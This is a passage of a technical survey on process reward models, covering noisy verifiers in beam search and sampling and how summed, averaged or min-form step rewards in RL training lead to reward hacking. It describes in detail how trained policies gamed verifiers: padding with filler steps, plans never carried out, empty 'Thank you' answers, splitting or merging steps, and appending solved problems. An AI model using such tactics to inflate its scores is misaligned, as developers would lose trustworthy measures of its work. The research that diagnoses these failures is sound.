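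### How wide a beam a noisy verifier supports

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on the useful width of a beam from the verifier's noise. They assume the noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, as in the best-of-N example. One of the n candidates is right, and its quality is Δ higher than that of the n − 1 wrong ones.

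For large n, the best of the n − 1 wrong scores lies on average about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) above the true quality of the wrong candidates. The right candidate has only one draw and gets no such boost. Its expected score stays ahead of the best wrong one as long as

Δ > σ√(2 log(n − 1))

Solving for n gives the maximum useful number of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

In their experiments, each of k partial solutions gets k continuations, so n = k² and the maximum width is √n̂, rounded down.

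| Δ/σ | Maximum candidates | Maximum beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 54 |

A modest improvement in the verifier raises the limit enough to allow a much wider search. Dalal and colleagues call the limit conservative because beam search keeps several candidates, so the right one can survive without ranking first.

They also expect search to do harm beyond the limit, but this does not follow from their model. As with best-of-N, this kind of noise makes selection less effective but not harmful. With Δ/σ = 1 and 16 candidates, far past the limit, the right candidate still gets the highest score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. The model also assumes that only one candidate is right, however many the policy samples. If the share of right candidates stays fixed instead, the top-scoring candidate becomes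 more likely to be right as the number of candidates grows.

The experiments used 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, which covers ten subjects, and three policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They compared a *Math-Shepherd* PRM with perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is under the policy that generated it. A width of 1 means taking a single sample without selection.

| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 → 4 (%) | PRM, width 1 → 4 (%) |
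|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 → 71.4 | 71.7 → 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 → 54.3 | 59.2 → 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 → 38.5 | 42.3 → 51.2 |

The choice of scorer determined whether search helped. The experiments do not test the formula, because the researchers did not measure Δ or σ. They stopped at width 4, where a single subject and random seed took about a week on one GPU, and never reached a width at which the PRM stopped helping.

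Before widening a search, they suggest comparing width 2 with a single sample on a small set of problems and checking the gap between the top two scores. Both checks take little compute. With perplexity as the score, 44% of the selections on biology questions had a gap below 0.1, so those choices were close to random.

### A sampler that can go back

Since pruning is irreversible in beam search, a natural remedy is to let the search undo steps. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, do this with a method called VGB. Its goal is to sample complete solutions with probability proportional to

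policy probability × final score

If the final score is 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, VGB aims to sample right solutions in proportion to how often the policy generates them. Because VGB does not look for the highest-scoring solution, one inflated score has less influence than in beam search.

If step scores were perfect, a sampler could draw exactly from the target distribution. It would choose each next step with probability proportional to the step's probability under the policy times its true value, which is the average final score of the policy's continuations from that step.

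Errors in the scores multiply across steps. Suppose a solution is a string of 50 letters, the policy picks a, b or c with equal probability at each step, and a string is right if it contains no c. Suppose also that the verifier's scores are exact, except that they are 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a. A string of 50 a's and a string of 50 b's should be equally likely, but step-by-step sampling makes the string of a's 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely.

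Delayed scores cause a different failure. If a step affects the scores only one step later, all candidates for the next step get the same score. Step-by-step guidance then has no effect, even though the next score would reveal a mistake.

VGB treats the possible partial solutions as a tree and takes a random walk on it:

1. Start with an empty solution.
2. With probability 1/2, stay in place for this move. This is a technical device that helps the walk settle into a stable distribution.
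3. Otherwise, give each possible next step a weight equal to its policy probability times the verifier's score for the result. Give the option of deleting the latest step a weight equal to the current partial solution's score. Pick one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.
4. After a set number of moves, return the solution if it is complete. If not, start again.

When the scores are exact, the weights of the next steps add up to the current score, so a move is equally likely to go forwards or back. If a partial solution instead has an inflated score of 0.6 and the weights of its next steps add up to only 0.2, the walk goes back with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, so later scores can correct an earlier one.

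The errors do not multiply, because the same score determines both how often the walk adds a step and how often it deletes that step. If the score is too high, the walk does both too often, and the two effects cancel in the long run. The walk therefore visits complete solutions in the right proportions, as long as their final scores are exact. Errors in the intermediate scores affect only how long this takes.

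Rohatgi and colleagues prove this under two assumptions. The final check must be exact, and every step score must lie within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For solutions of H steps, the number of moves needed in one run then grows roughly as

H² × (1 + ε)⁴

A run ends on a complete solution with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the method needs on the order of H runs, and the total computation grows as H³. Drawing complete solutions until one passes the final check can take exponentially many attempts in H.

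The assumption about step scores is strict. A partial solution that can no longer succeed must score exactly zero. Search also tends to find overrated steps, which raise the bound on the number of moves. If a partial solution with a 1% chance of success scores 0.9, then 1 + ε is at least 90, and the bound grows by a factor of 90⁴, or about 66 million.

A second theorem assumes only a limit on the average ratio between scores and true values over correct solutions, and does not require an exact final check. It gives a weaker guarantee, that VGB assigns most of the target solutions a reasonable share of their proper probability, and best-of-N can then choose among VGB's outputs. The bound on the number of moves rises to roughly H⁵. The researchers show that some weaker conditions, including a limit on the difference between scores and true values, are not enough for any efficient method. A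 verifier can therefore have a small error by the usual measures and still be unsafe to follow step by step.

The experiments with VGB are small and include no mathematics problems. In one, a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for Python functions. VGB matched the target distribution of test lengths better than step-by-step sampling did (an error of 69.8 against 92.2), but the two methods did not clearly differ in the types of object tested or the number of distinct tests. The benefits mostly required extra computation.

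### When guided search still pays

Guided search works best with a small budget, on problems that the policy can solve but usually doesn't. Snell and colleagues chose between beam search and best-of-N according to each problem's difficulty, and nearly matched best-of-64 with only 16 solutions per problem. That count excludes the 2,048 samples per problem they used to estimate difficulty. When they estimated difficulty from the PRM's own scores, the reduction in samples held at low budgets but partly disappeared at higher ones.

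Search can also let a small model stand in for a large one. The 2025 version of the study compared a small model using search with a model about 14 times larger, giving each the same total computation for training and answering. The small model with search did better on easier problems, or when the model would generate little text relative to its training data. The larger model did better on hard problems and when the model would generate a lot of text.

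*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) studied the same question with open models, and Snell and colleagues cite it as an independent reproduction of their main findings. According to Dalal and colleagues, it shows that the best method depends on the policy, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. It tests several methods, including diverse verifier tree search, which divides the budget among separate beam searches so that the candidates cannot all descend from one high-scoring opening. Earlier work that it cites found this better than ordinary beam search on easy and medium problems with large budgets. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PRM-based search was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets.

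These gains depend on a verifier that suits the task. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* kept four partial solutions per round and increased the number of continuations for each from 4 to 12. At 12, its PRM beat a value model trained on final answers by 4.9% on two datasets, and its advantage was clearest at the larger settings. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) used a 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM to guide beam search on data analysis tasks. As the budget grew, accuracy fell from 33.6% to 30.9%, then rose to 32.4%. The paper links this to reward hacking, but the change is small and uneven and could have other causes.

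Changing how the search uses the scores can also help. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varied how much text the policy writes between scorings. Adjusting this interval gave up to 3.1% higher accuracy than beam search and used less than half the computation. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) added a penalty to the step scores to limit over-optimization. With a budget of 64 and the small model Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was:

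| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Beam search without a PRM | 53.0 |
| Best-of-N with the PRM | 65.8 |
| Step-by-step search with the PRM | 66.4 |
| Step-by-step search with the penalty | 70.2 |

Ordinary step-by-step guidance added only 0.6 points to best-of-N in this test, and almost all of the further gain came from the penalty.

Scoring whole solutions can also work better than guiding the search with step scores. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which need not write text from left to right, on GSM8K. Ranking complete answers with an outcome reward model beat PRM guidance by 10 points with 8 samples and by 13 points with 32. The two methods used different verifiers, so the gap does not come from the search procedure alone.

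## Why summed step scores reward padding, and how to bound them

Reinforcement learning, unlike search, changes the policy itself, making rewarded behavior more common. In each round, the policy generates several solutions to each problem, and the verifier scores their steps. The training algorithm then converts these scores into credit for each step, which determines whether that step becomes more or less likely. The standard method adds scores together, which rewards the policy for writing more steps.

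### Returns and advantages

The return of a step is the total reward from that step to the end of the solution:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The examples below use γ = 1, so the return is a plain sum. The return excludes rewards from earlier steps because a step cannot affect them.

The advantage of a step is its return minus a baseline, which estimates the return the policy usually gets. The update changes the log-probability of each step in proportion to its advantage. Suppose two solutions to a problem have returns of 2 and 1. An algorithm that used the returns directly would try to make both more likely. With a baseline of 1.5, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, so the first solution becomes more likely and the second less likely.

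Algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the return, while RLOO uses the average return of the other solutions to the same problem. Most setups also penalize KL divergence from the starting policy, which slows the policy's drift but doesn't change which solutions the verifier scores highly.

A step's return includes the scores of all later steps, so one filler line with a score of 0.9 at the end of a solution adds 0.9 to the return of every earlier step.

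### How padding outweighs a right answer

An early demonstration of the problem comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. Apart from a KL penalty, their reward for a whole solution was

5 × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if not) + 1 × (sum of the step scores)

Six filler steps scored at 0.9 each earn 5.4, more than the 5 for a correct answer. In the problem about Mira's change, the correct Solution A earns 5 + 2.45 = 7.45, and the wrong Solution B earns 4.21. Adding four filler lines at 0.9 each raises Solution B to 7.81, above Solution A.

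A padded solution gets an even higher return if its answer is right, so this reward does not favour wrong answers as such. But the reward for a right answer is added only once, while every padding step adds more until the solution reaches its maximum length. When the solutions in a batch differ by dozens of steps, most of the variation in their returns comes from length, and correctness has little effect on the update.

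Gao, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, using a PRM they had trained on hard labels from eight continuations per step. The solutions grew longer and split into many short steps. One solution, for finding the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, opened with "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97). Later steps consisted of only an emoji (0.20) or the word "ready" (0.12) or "nothing" (0.13).

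This solution had a return of 146.42. Since a step earns at most 1 and a right answer earns 5, the solution must have had at least 142 steps. The PRM correctly gave the late steps low scores, but any score above zero still adds to the sum.

Accuracy on MATH was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on right answers alone. With the raw step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first of five epochs and got worse later. Adding an outcome reward model instead left accuracy at 30.6%. The researchers suggest that a model that predicts correctness adds nothing when a program already checks it.

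### Why penalizing or averaging over length failed

Two common ways to discourage long outputs are to penalize each step and to divide the score by the number of steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested both without any training. They took a solution to a word problem and padded it in three ways: with nonsense steps such as "Step done", with copies of a middle step, and with copies of the final sentence. Then they checked whether the padded versions had higher returns than the original.

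With the length penalty, the first two kinds of padding still received much higher returns. A constant penalty subtracts c from each step's score, so filler steps that score above c still raise the total, and a solution can add any number of them. Raising c enough to prevent this would also make useful steps lower the total, since they often score no higher than filler. The paper describes its penalty as constant, but the formula in its appendix subtracts k·c from the score of step k, so the penalty grows with each step. This eventually stops padding from raising the total, but with c = 0.01, a line that scores 0.9 still raises it until step 90.

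Averaging the step scores instead of summing them bounds the result, but padding a solution with high-scoring steps still raises it. With enough copies of the final sentence added, the padded solution scored higher than the original under both remedies.

Standard normalization of the step scores only delayed the failure in training. Accuracy was 29.7% after two epochs and 12.4% after five.

### Clip and Delta

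Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two other changes to the step rewards. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

With the threshold η = 0.8, every step of Solution A gets 0. In Solution B, the false step gets 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40 and the others get 0. The totals are 0 and −0.40, so the correct solution now scores higher. A filler line can no longer raise the total, and it lowers the total if it scores below the threshold.

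Under Clip, though, a step can only lose reward, so a solution with hardly any steps gets close to the maximum step reward, and only the reward for a right answer gives the policy a reason to write more. Clip also doesn't penalize filler that scores above the threshold η. A high threshold penalizes sound steps that the PRM happens to score a little low.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. If a solution has K steps with scores s₁ to s_K, the rewards are

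- sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for every step before the second-to-last,
- sₖ for the second-to-last step,
- 0 for the last step, where the reward for a right answer takes over.

In the return, each score that one reward subtracts comes back in the next, and almost everything cancels:

(sₖ − sₖ₊₁) + (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ₊₂) + … + s_K₋₁ = sₖ

Each step before the last therefore has a return equal to its own score plus the reward for a right answer, no matter how many steps follow. For Solution B, which gets no reward for its answer, this gives:

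| Step | Score | Delta reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Later padding can no longer raise the credit of earlier steps. But a filler line still gets its own score as credit, so restating the question (0.98) gets more than multiplying 4 by 3 (0.80). The last step gets no step score, so at any point, adding another filler line scored at 0.9 gives 0.9 more credit than finishing would. Since a right answer is worth 5, that extra credit offsets a drop of up to 18 percentage points in the chance of answering correctly.

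Combining the two methods closes this gap. If Clip comes first, the return of a step is its clipped score plus the reward for a right answer, so filler above the threshold earns exactly as much as finishing. The combination also had the highest greedy accuracy on MATH, meaning accuracy when the policy always picks its most probable next token:

| Reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Accuracy with random sampling (%) |
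|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| With Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

These methods prevented the collapse, but the step scores then contributed little. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the bounded step rewards changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with rewarding right answers alone. The gains were somewhat larger for randomly sampled answers.

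### Crediting steps by the worst score

Cheng and colleagues carry the lowest-score rule over from search to training. Their method, PURE, trains the policy to raise the score of its worst step. If w is the position of the worst step, the min-form return is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w

Steps up to the worst one share its score, since the earlier ones led to it. Steps after it get nothing, because they cannot change the minimum. PURE's scores can be negative, as in this example:

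| Step | Score | Summed return | Min-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The summed return gives the faulty third step a positive value because the next step's positive score outweighs its own negative one. It also gives the most credit to the first step, whose return includes every score. The min-form return stays within the range of the individual scores, so padding cannot inflate it. However, it blames sound steps before an error as much as the error itself, much as training on only the final answer does.

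PURE reaches this return by rescaling the rewards, so the rest of the training code can go on adding them up. Each score gets a softmax weight that favours low scores:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and every other step gets zero. Summing these values from any step onwards gives the min-form return. With T = 0.1, the value used in the main runs, the four rewards above become nearly 0, 0, −0.5 and 0. With T = 1 they become 0.12, 0.12, −0.27 and 0.12, and the first step's return is again slightly positive.

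When scores are close together, the approximation slightly rewards padding. At T = 0.1, adding Solution B's two opening lines to Solution A raises the total by about 0.02. The same lines would add about 0.07 to an average and 1.96 to a sum.

### What happened in PURE's training runs

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM they had trained on PRM800K. With summed returns, training collapsed by step 25, even in a run that also checked final answers on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before this training.

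Min-form returns kept training stable for more than 200 steps. The same policy reached 49.3% accuracy when trained on PRM scores alone and 48.3% when trained on final-answer checks alone, and PRM-based training needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Near step 270 of the PRM-only run, the PRM's scores for the solutions rose sharply while their accuracy fell. The 49.3% comes from the best saved checkpoint, and choosing that checkpoint required correct answers, which the PRM-only method was supposed to make unnecessary.

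The researchers sorted the reward hacking in their experiments into three types, each with its own cause.

**Thinking without solving.** With summed returns, the policy wrote plans and never carried them out. In a trigonometry problem, it listed seven steps, such as combining constant terms and applying known identities, but never calculated a value. Planning steps tend to score higher than calculations because they contain less that could be wrong. Summed returns widen this gap because the plan comes first, so its return includes the scores of all later steps.

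The policy learned to write solutions as one very long step when the baseline subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step once for every step in a solution. Suppose two solutions each have a total step reward of 0.8 and the average per step is 0.2. A one-step solution keeps 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a four-step solution keeps 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0. The policy therefore left out the blank lines that separate steps, so the PRM scored a whole solution as a single step. PURE avoids this by spreading the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum length, which is the same for every solution.

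In this type of failure, the policy wrote **no real steps**, only "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step cannot depend on whether a solution follows. A harmless opening therefore gets a high score even when the policy stops there. The failure near step 270 was of this type, which eventually appeared in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented it in PURE's main experiments.

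Checking answers did not prevent another kind of collapse. In a run that combined both rewards and doubled the weight of the PRM scores, wrong solutions were long and repetitive for some time without harming training. At step 361, the policy began to produce repetitive solutions whose answers the checker marked correct. It learned the pattern within five updates, and accuracy fell abruptly at step 365.

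The timing suggests that these solutions caused the collapse. The researchers tried to block them by withholding the reward from solutions with a high repetition score, which measures how much text recurs word for word. This made little difference because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, so the attempt didn't show whether these solutions were the cause.

### Does the min-form return hold up?

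In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) reran PURE's code with new verifiers and three random seeds per setup. One verifier was an ordinary PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The other was trained without labels, using the probabilities a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" marks placed after each step.

| Policy | PRM trained on human labels | PRM trained without labels |
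|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked in under 50 updates | No hacking in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred updates | No hacking in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked after about 30 updates | Hacked after about 100 updates |

With the first verifier, the policy eventually wrote empty or nearly empty answers, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. This is PURE's third type, but it appeared much sooner than in the original runs. The timings are hard to compare because the PRMs differed and Gadetsky and colleagues used twice PURE's learning rate for training on PRM scores alone.

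The second PRM led Qwen2.5-7B to write one correct opening sentence and stop. For |2n − 7| = 3, it only named the two cases to consider, and the PRM scored this 0.99. When the researchers trained a third PRM on the second one's judgements, the policy put a complete solution into one long step. PURE attributes one-step answers to the step-level baseline, but these runs used PURE's code, which replaces that baseline.

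Another possible explanation is the min-form return itself. Every extra step is one more chance of a low score, so the policy gains by giving the verifier fewer steps to score. Summed returns have the opposite effect. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, presents PURE as a solution to the bias of summed returns. PURE does solve that problem, but in the later runs policies still hacked the same PRMs in other ways.

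### Rewarding progress instead of promise

Bounding the total is one way to make padding unprofitable. Another is to reward the change that a step makes. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define the reward for a step as

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

Suppose a model solves Mira's problem 60% of the time from the start, 60% after restating the question, and 90% after writing "4 × 3 = 12". If each step's reward were the chance of success after that step, the restatement would earn 0.6. If the reward is progress, meaning the change in that chance, the restatement earns 0 and the multiplication earns 0.3. Over a whole solution, the progress rewards add up to the final chance minus the initial one, which cannot exceed 1.

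Progress is measured as the change in a prover model's chance of success, and the prover has to differ from the policy being trained. An algorithm that rewards right answers already credits each step with its effect on the policy's own success, so measuring progress on the policy itself would add no information. A very strong or very weak prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds or fails from almost any point in a solution, and no step changes its chances much.

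One way to build a prover is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If the policy's chance from some point is p, the prover's is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose one possible step leaves the policy with a 5% chance and another with a 15% chance:

| K | After the weaker step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
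| 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

A moderate K separates the two steps best. In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32.

For training, Setlur and colleagues credited each step with the policy's own chance of success plus a multiple of the prover's progress. This made Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters over 7% more accurate than training with an outcome reward model alone, and the smaller model matched the accuracy of that baseline with about a sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies. A weaker model can therefore help train a stronger one, as long as it can distinguish between the stronger model's steps.

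They also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success after each step without subtracting its chance before the step. The policy then began its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and failed to solve the problems. In theory this change should make no difference. The chance before a step is the same for every step the policy could write next, so subtracting it works like a baseline and would cancel out if each update covered all possible steps. Real updates use only a few samples, so the policy can learn to repeat a trivial line that earns positive reward before it finds anything better.

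Progress rewards still depend on how well the verifier estimates those chances. If a confident but empty sentence raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.7, it earns 0.1. A later step loses that 0.1 if the estimate falls back to 0.6, but the total reward keeps the gain if the estimate stays high.

### When differences leave the best solution unchanged

Rewards built from differences have a long history in reinforcement learning. Potential-based shaping, a method from 1999, gives every state a number Φ, its potential, and adds the reward

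γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This addition does not change which actions are best. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the extra rewards from any step onwards add up to −Φ(current state), whatever the policy does next. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that, for this to hold, the discount must match the one in the return and the final potential must be zero. A bonus for every good step does not have this form, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer attempts or delay the ending.

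Delta looks similar, but it subtracts the next step's score from the current step's. Its return includes the current step's score, so it does change which step is best. Progress rewards, as Setlur and colleagues use them, also change the credit for each step, because they are meant to make the policy try steps that help the prover.

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) use reward shaping to derive a step reward that is never positive. Their verifier estimates h, the probability that a step makes a right answer unreachable, given that every earlier step was sound. The step's reward is log(1 − h), and the rewards for a solution sum to the logarithm of its estimated chance of being right. Three steps with a 5% risk each leave an 86% chance. Adding five filler lines with a 1% risk each would lower that to 82%, so padding slightly reduces the total reward.

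The paper justifies this design with the reward-shaping guarantee, but that guarantee does not protect the policy here, because the original reward is zero at every step and the potential at the end is the verifier's own estimate. The policy is therefore maximizing that estimate, and any protection against padding comes from the sign of the rewards. As with Clip, a very short answer has few chances to lose reward, unless the verifier scores it as a dead end. In the paper's training runs, rewards from other PRMs kept rising while accuracy fell. The new reward avoided this and gave results similar to those from checking final answers.

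*SHAPE* (2026) makes the discount in the shaping reward depend on the length of each reasoning segment. If a filler passage leaves the potential at 0.50, it earns nothing without a discount, but with a discount of 0.98 it earns 0.98 × 0.50 − 0.50 = −0.01. This favors shorter solutions, but because the shaping discount differs from the one in the ordinary return, the method loses the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy. The paper reports better accuracy with fewer tokens.

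### Giving less credit to correct but useless steps

Even without summed scores, rewarding a solution for being correct so far can bring padding back. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model to find the first mistake in each wrong solution, and gives the tokens before and after it different advantages. A parameter λ sets how much positive credit the tokens before the mistake get. If λ is above zero, a policy can earn credit on a failed solution by writing a longer correct opening before its mistake. The researchers therefore set λ to zero, and they treat solutions that exceed the length limit as wrong from the first token.

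Suppose two of eight equally long solutions are right and the other six go wrong halfway through. Ordinary training on final answers gives each token an advantage of 1.73 in the right solutions and −0.58 in the wrong ones. With λ = 0, Han and colleagues' method sets the advantage to zero for tokens before the mistake, then shifts all the advantages so that they average zero. They become 1.52 for right solutions, −0.22 before a mistake and −0.79 after it. Training still slightly discourages the sound opening of a wrong solution, but much less than the mistake. Across 12 combinations of models and tasks, the method beat training on final answers by 7%.

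Penalizing repetition is a more direct approach. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave small models +1 for each sentence that agreed with a source text and −1 for each that did not. The models learned to write accurate sentences that added no information. The paper's remedy treats an accurate sentence as redundant if it is too similar to an earlier one. PURE's repetitive solutions suggest a weakness in such filters, since a policy can learn to reword its padding until the similarity measure no longer detects it.

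Developers can also phase out the step rewards before the policy learns to exploit them. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent earned process rewards for behaviour such as inspecting footage and reflecting on its work. When the weight on these rewards was fixed, the process score kept rising after update 30 while the task score fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced this problem. The agent then had an average task score of 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on outcomes alone.

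## Splitting and merging steps when scores are averaged

Averaging the step scores removes the reward for length alone, because twenty steps that each score 0.9 have the same average as two such steps. But an average gives every step equal weight, and the policy determines where steps begin and end, so it can change its reward by dividing the same reasoning into more steps (step splitting) or fewer (step merging). Rahman and colleagues saw both in training runs they first reported in December 2025.

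Their generative verifier writes a short check of the reasoning in each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They fine-tuned it from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the majority-vote labels described earlier. They first trained the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to put each step between a pair of step tags, using 113,000 worked solutions. They then trained it on 17,000 problems, for each of which it wrote 16 solutions.

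Rahman and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward of the 16 solutions from each solution's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. They tried four ways of turning the verifier's output into rewards or advantages.

### Splitting correct steps to dilute a mistake

The step-augmented reward averages the step judgements and adds the verdict:

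reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

The verifier marks k of the n steps correct, and y is 1 if its verdict is yes and 0 if the verdict is no. Suppose a solution has four steps, one of them wrong, and the verdict is no. The solution's reward is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the policy splits the three correct steps into 19 and leaves the wrong step whole, the reward rises to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, although the reasoning is the same.

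The gain matters because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, even though a solution with a no verdict earns at most 0.4 and one with a yes verdict earns at least 0.6. In a group of just these two solutions, the mean is 0.34 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for a wrong and a right solution with rewards of 0 and 1. Whenever all 16 solutions to a problem get the same verdict, every difference in reward comes from the share of correct steps, and splitting correct steps raises that share if the solution contains a mistake.

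The reward and the average number of steps rose together during training. One problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. The policy solved it in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, but the longer one takes three steps to rewrite 17 in base b as b + 7, while the shorter one takes one.

The longer solution also mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 greater than 16, then rules it out two steps later. If the verifier marks the step that lists 14 wrong, the average score falls by 0.4/39, or about 0.01. The same mistake in a 19-step solution would lower the average by about twice as much.

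Another of the four methods, selective advantage, led to even more splitting, although it doesn't average step scores. It computes an advantage from the verdict alone, then keeps positive advantages only on steps marked correct and negative ones only on steps marked incorrect, setting the rest to zero. This is meant to avoid penalizing correct steps in a failed solution or rewarding incorrect steps in a successful one.

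The number of steps grew throughout training. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the verifier, which performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect, so most steps kept their advantages. Under the formula, steps marked correct keep their advantages only in solutions with a yes verdict. In solutions with a no verdict, they get zero, so a long failed solution with few marked errors avoids most of its penalty. The policy therefore benefits in both cases from writing more than the verifier can check.

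### Merging everything into one step

Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps seems to solve the problem. *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a policy and a verifier together, gives each step +1/K if the verifier marks it correct and −1/K if not, where K is the number of steps in the solution. The stated aim is to remove any bias towards a particular number of steps, and a flawless solution earns 1 in total whether it has one step or twenty.

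The bias returns when the algorithm normalizes these rewards, because it subtracts a mean once for every step, as PURE's step-level baseline did. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all step rewards in the group, a solution with K steps and a total reward of T has this advantage at its first step:

(T − K·μ) / σ

If one flawless solution is written as a single step and another as four, the single step gets a reward of 1 and each of the four steps gets 0.25. These five rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

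| Solution | Total reward | Mean subtracted | Advantage at first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 0.4 | +2 |
| Four steps | 1 | 1.6 | −2 |

Training would push the policy towards the single step. If most steps in the group are wrong, μ is negative, so additional steps raise the advantage instead.

Rahman and colleagues adopted this formula as their global step reward, with a weight of 0.2 against 0.8 for the verdict. The policy learned to put whole solutions inside a single pair of step tags, which earned 1/1. The verifier still tried to break such a solution into several steps, but it typically marked the first of them correct, and K stayed at 1.

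*RL Tango* used the formula with more safeguards against reward hacking. Its outcome reward came from known answers, and in the GRPO runs the weight on the step rewards started at 0.1 and decayed towards 0.001 to reduce the risk later in training. After 200 updates, its policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a policy trained on final answers alone.

Another option is to penalize the number of steps directly. *Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues) replaces the plain average with a weighted average of the step scores, divided by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps. If every step scores s, the reward is 0.76s for one step, 0.52s for four and 0.32s for twenty. Splitting the four-step solution from the earlier example into twenty steps would now lower its reward, but merging steps would raise it. A separate reward for correct answers limits how far merging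 can go.

In their training runs, responses grew steadily when the reward was the average, lowest or highest step score, but became shorter late in training with the new rule. Adding steps cannot raise the lowest score, so diluting mistakes cannot explain all of that growth.

### Appending problems that are already solved

A reward that ignores the step judgements gives the policy no incentive to split or merge steps. The process-aware reward, the simplest of the four, gives every token in a solution an advantage based only on the verdict. The step judgements still affect the verdict indirectly, because the verifier writes them first. Without rules on format, however, the policy learned another exploit, which was to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve.

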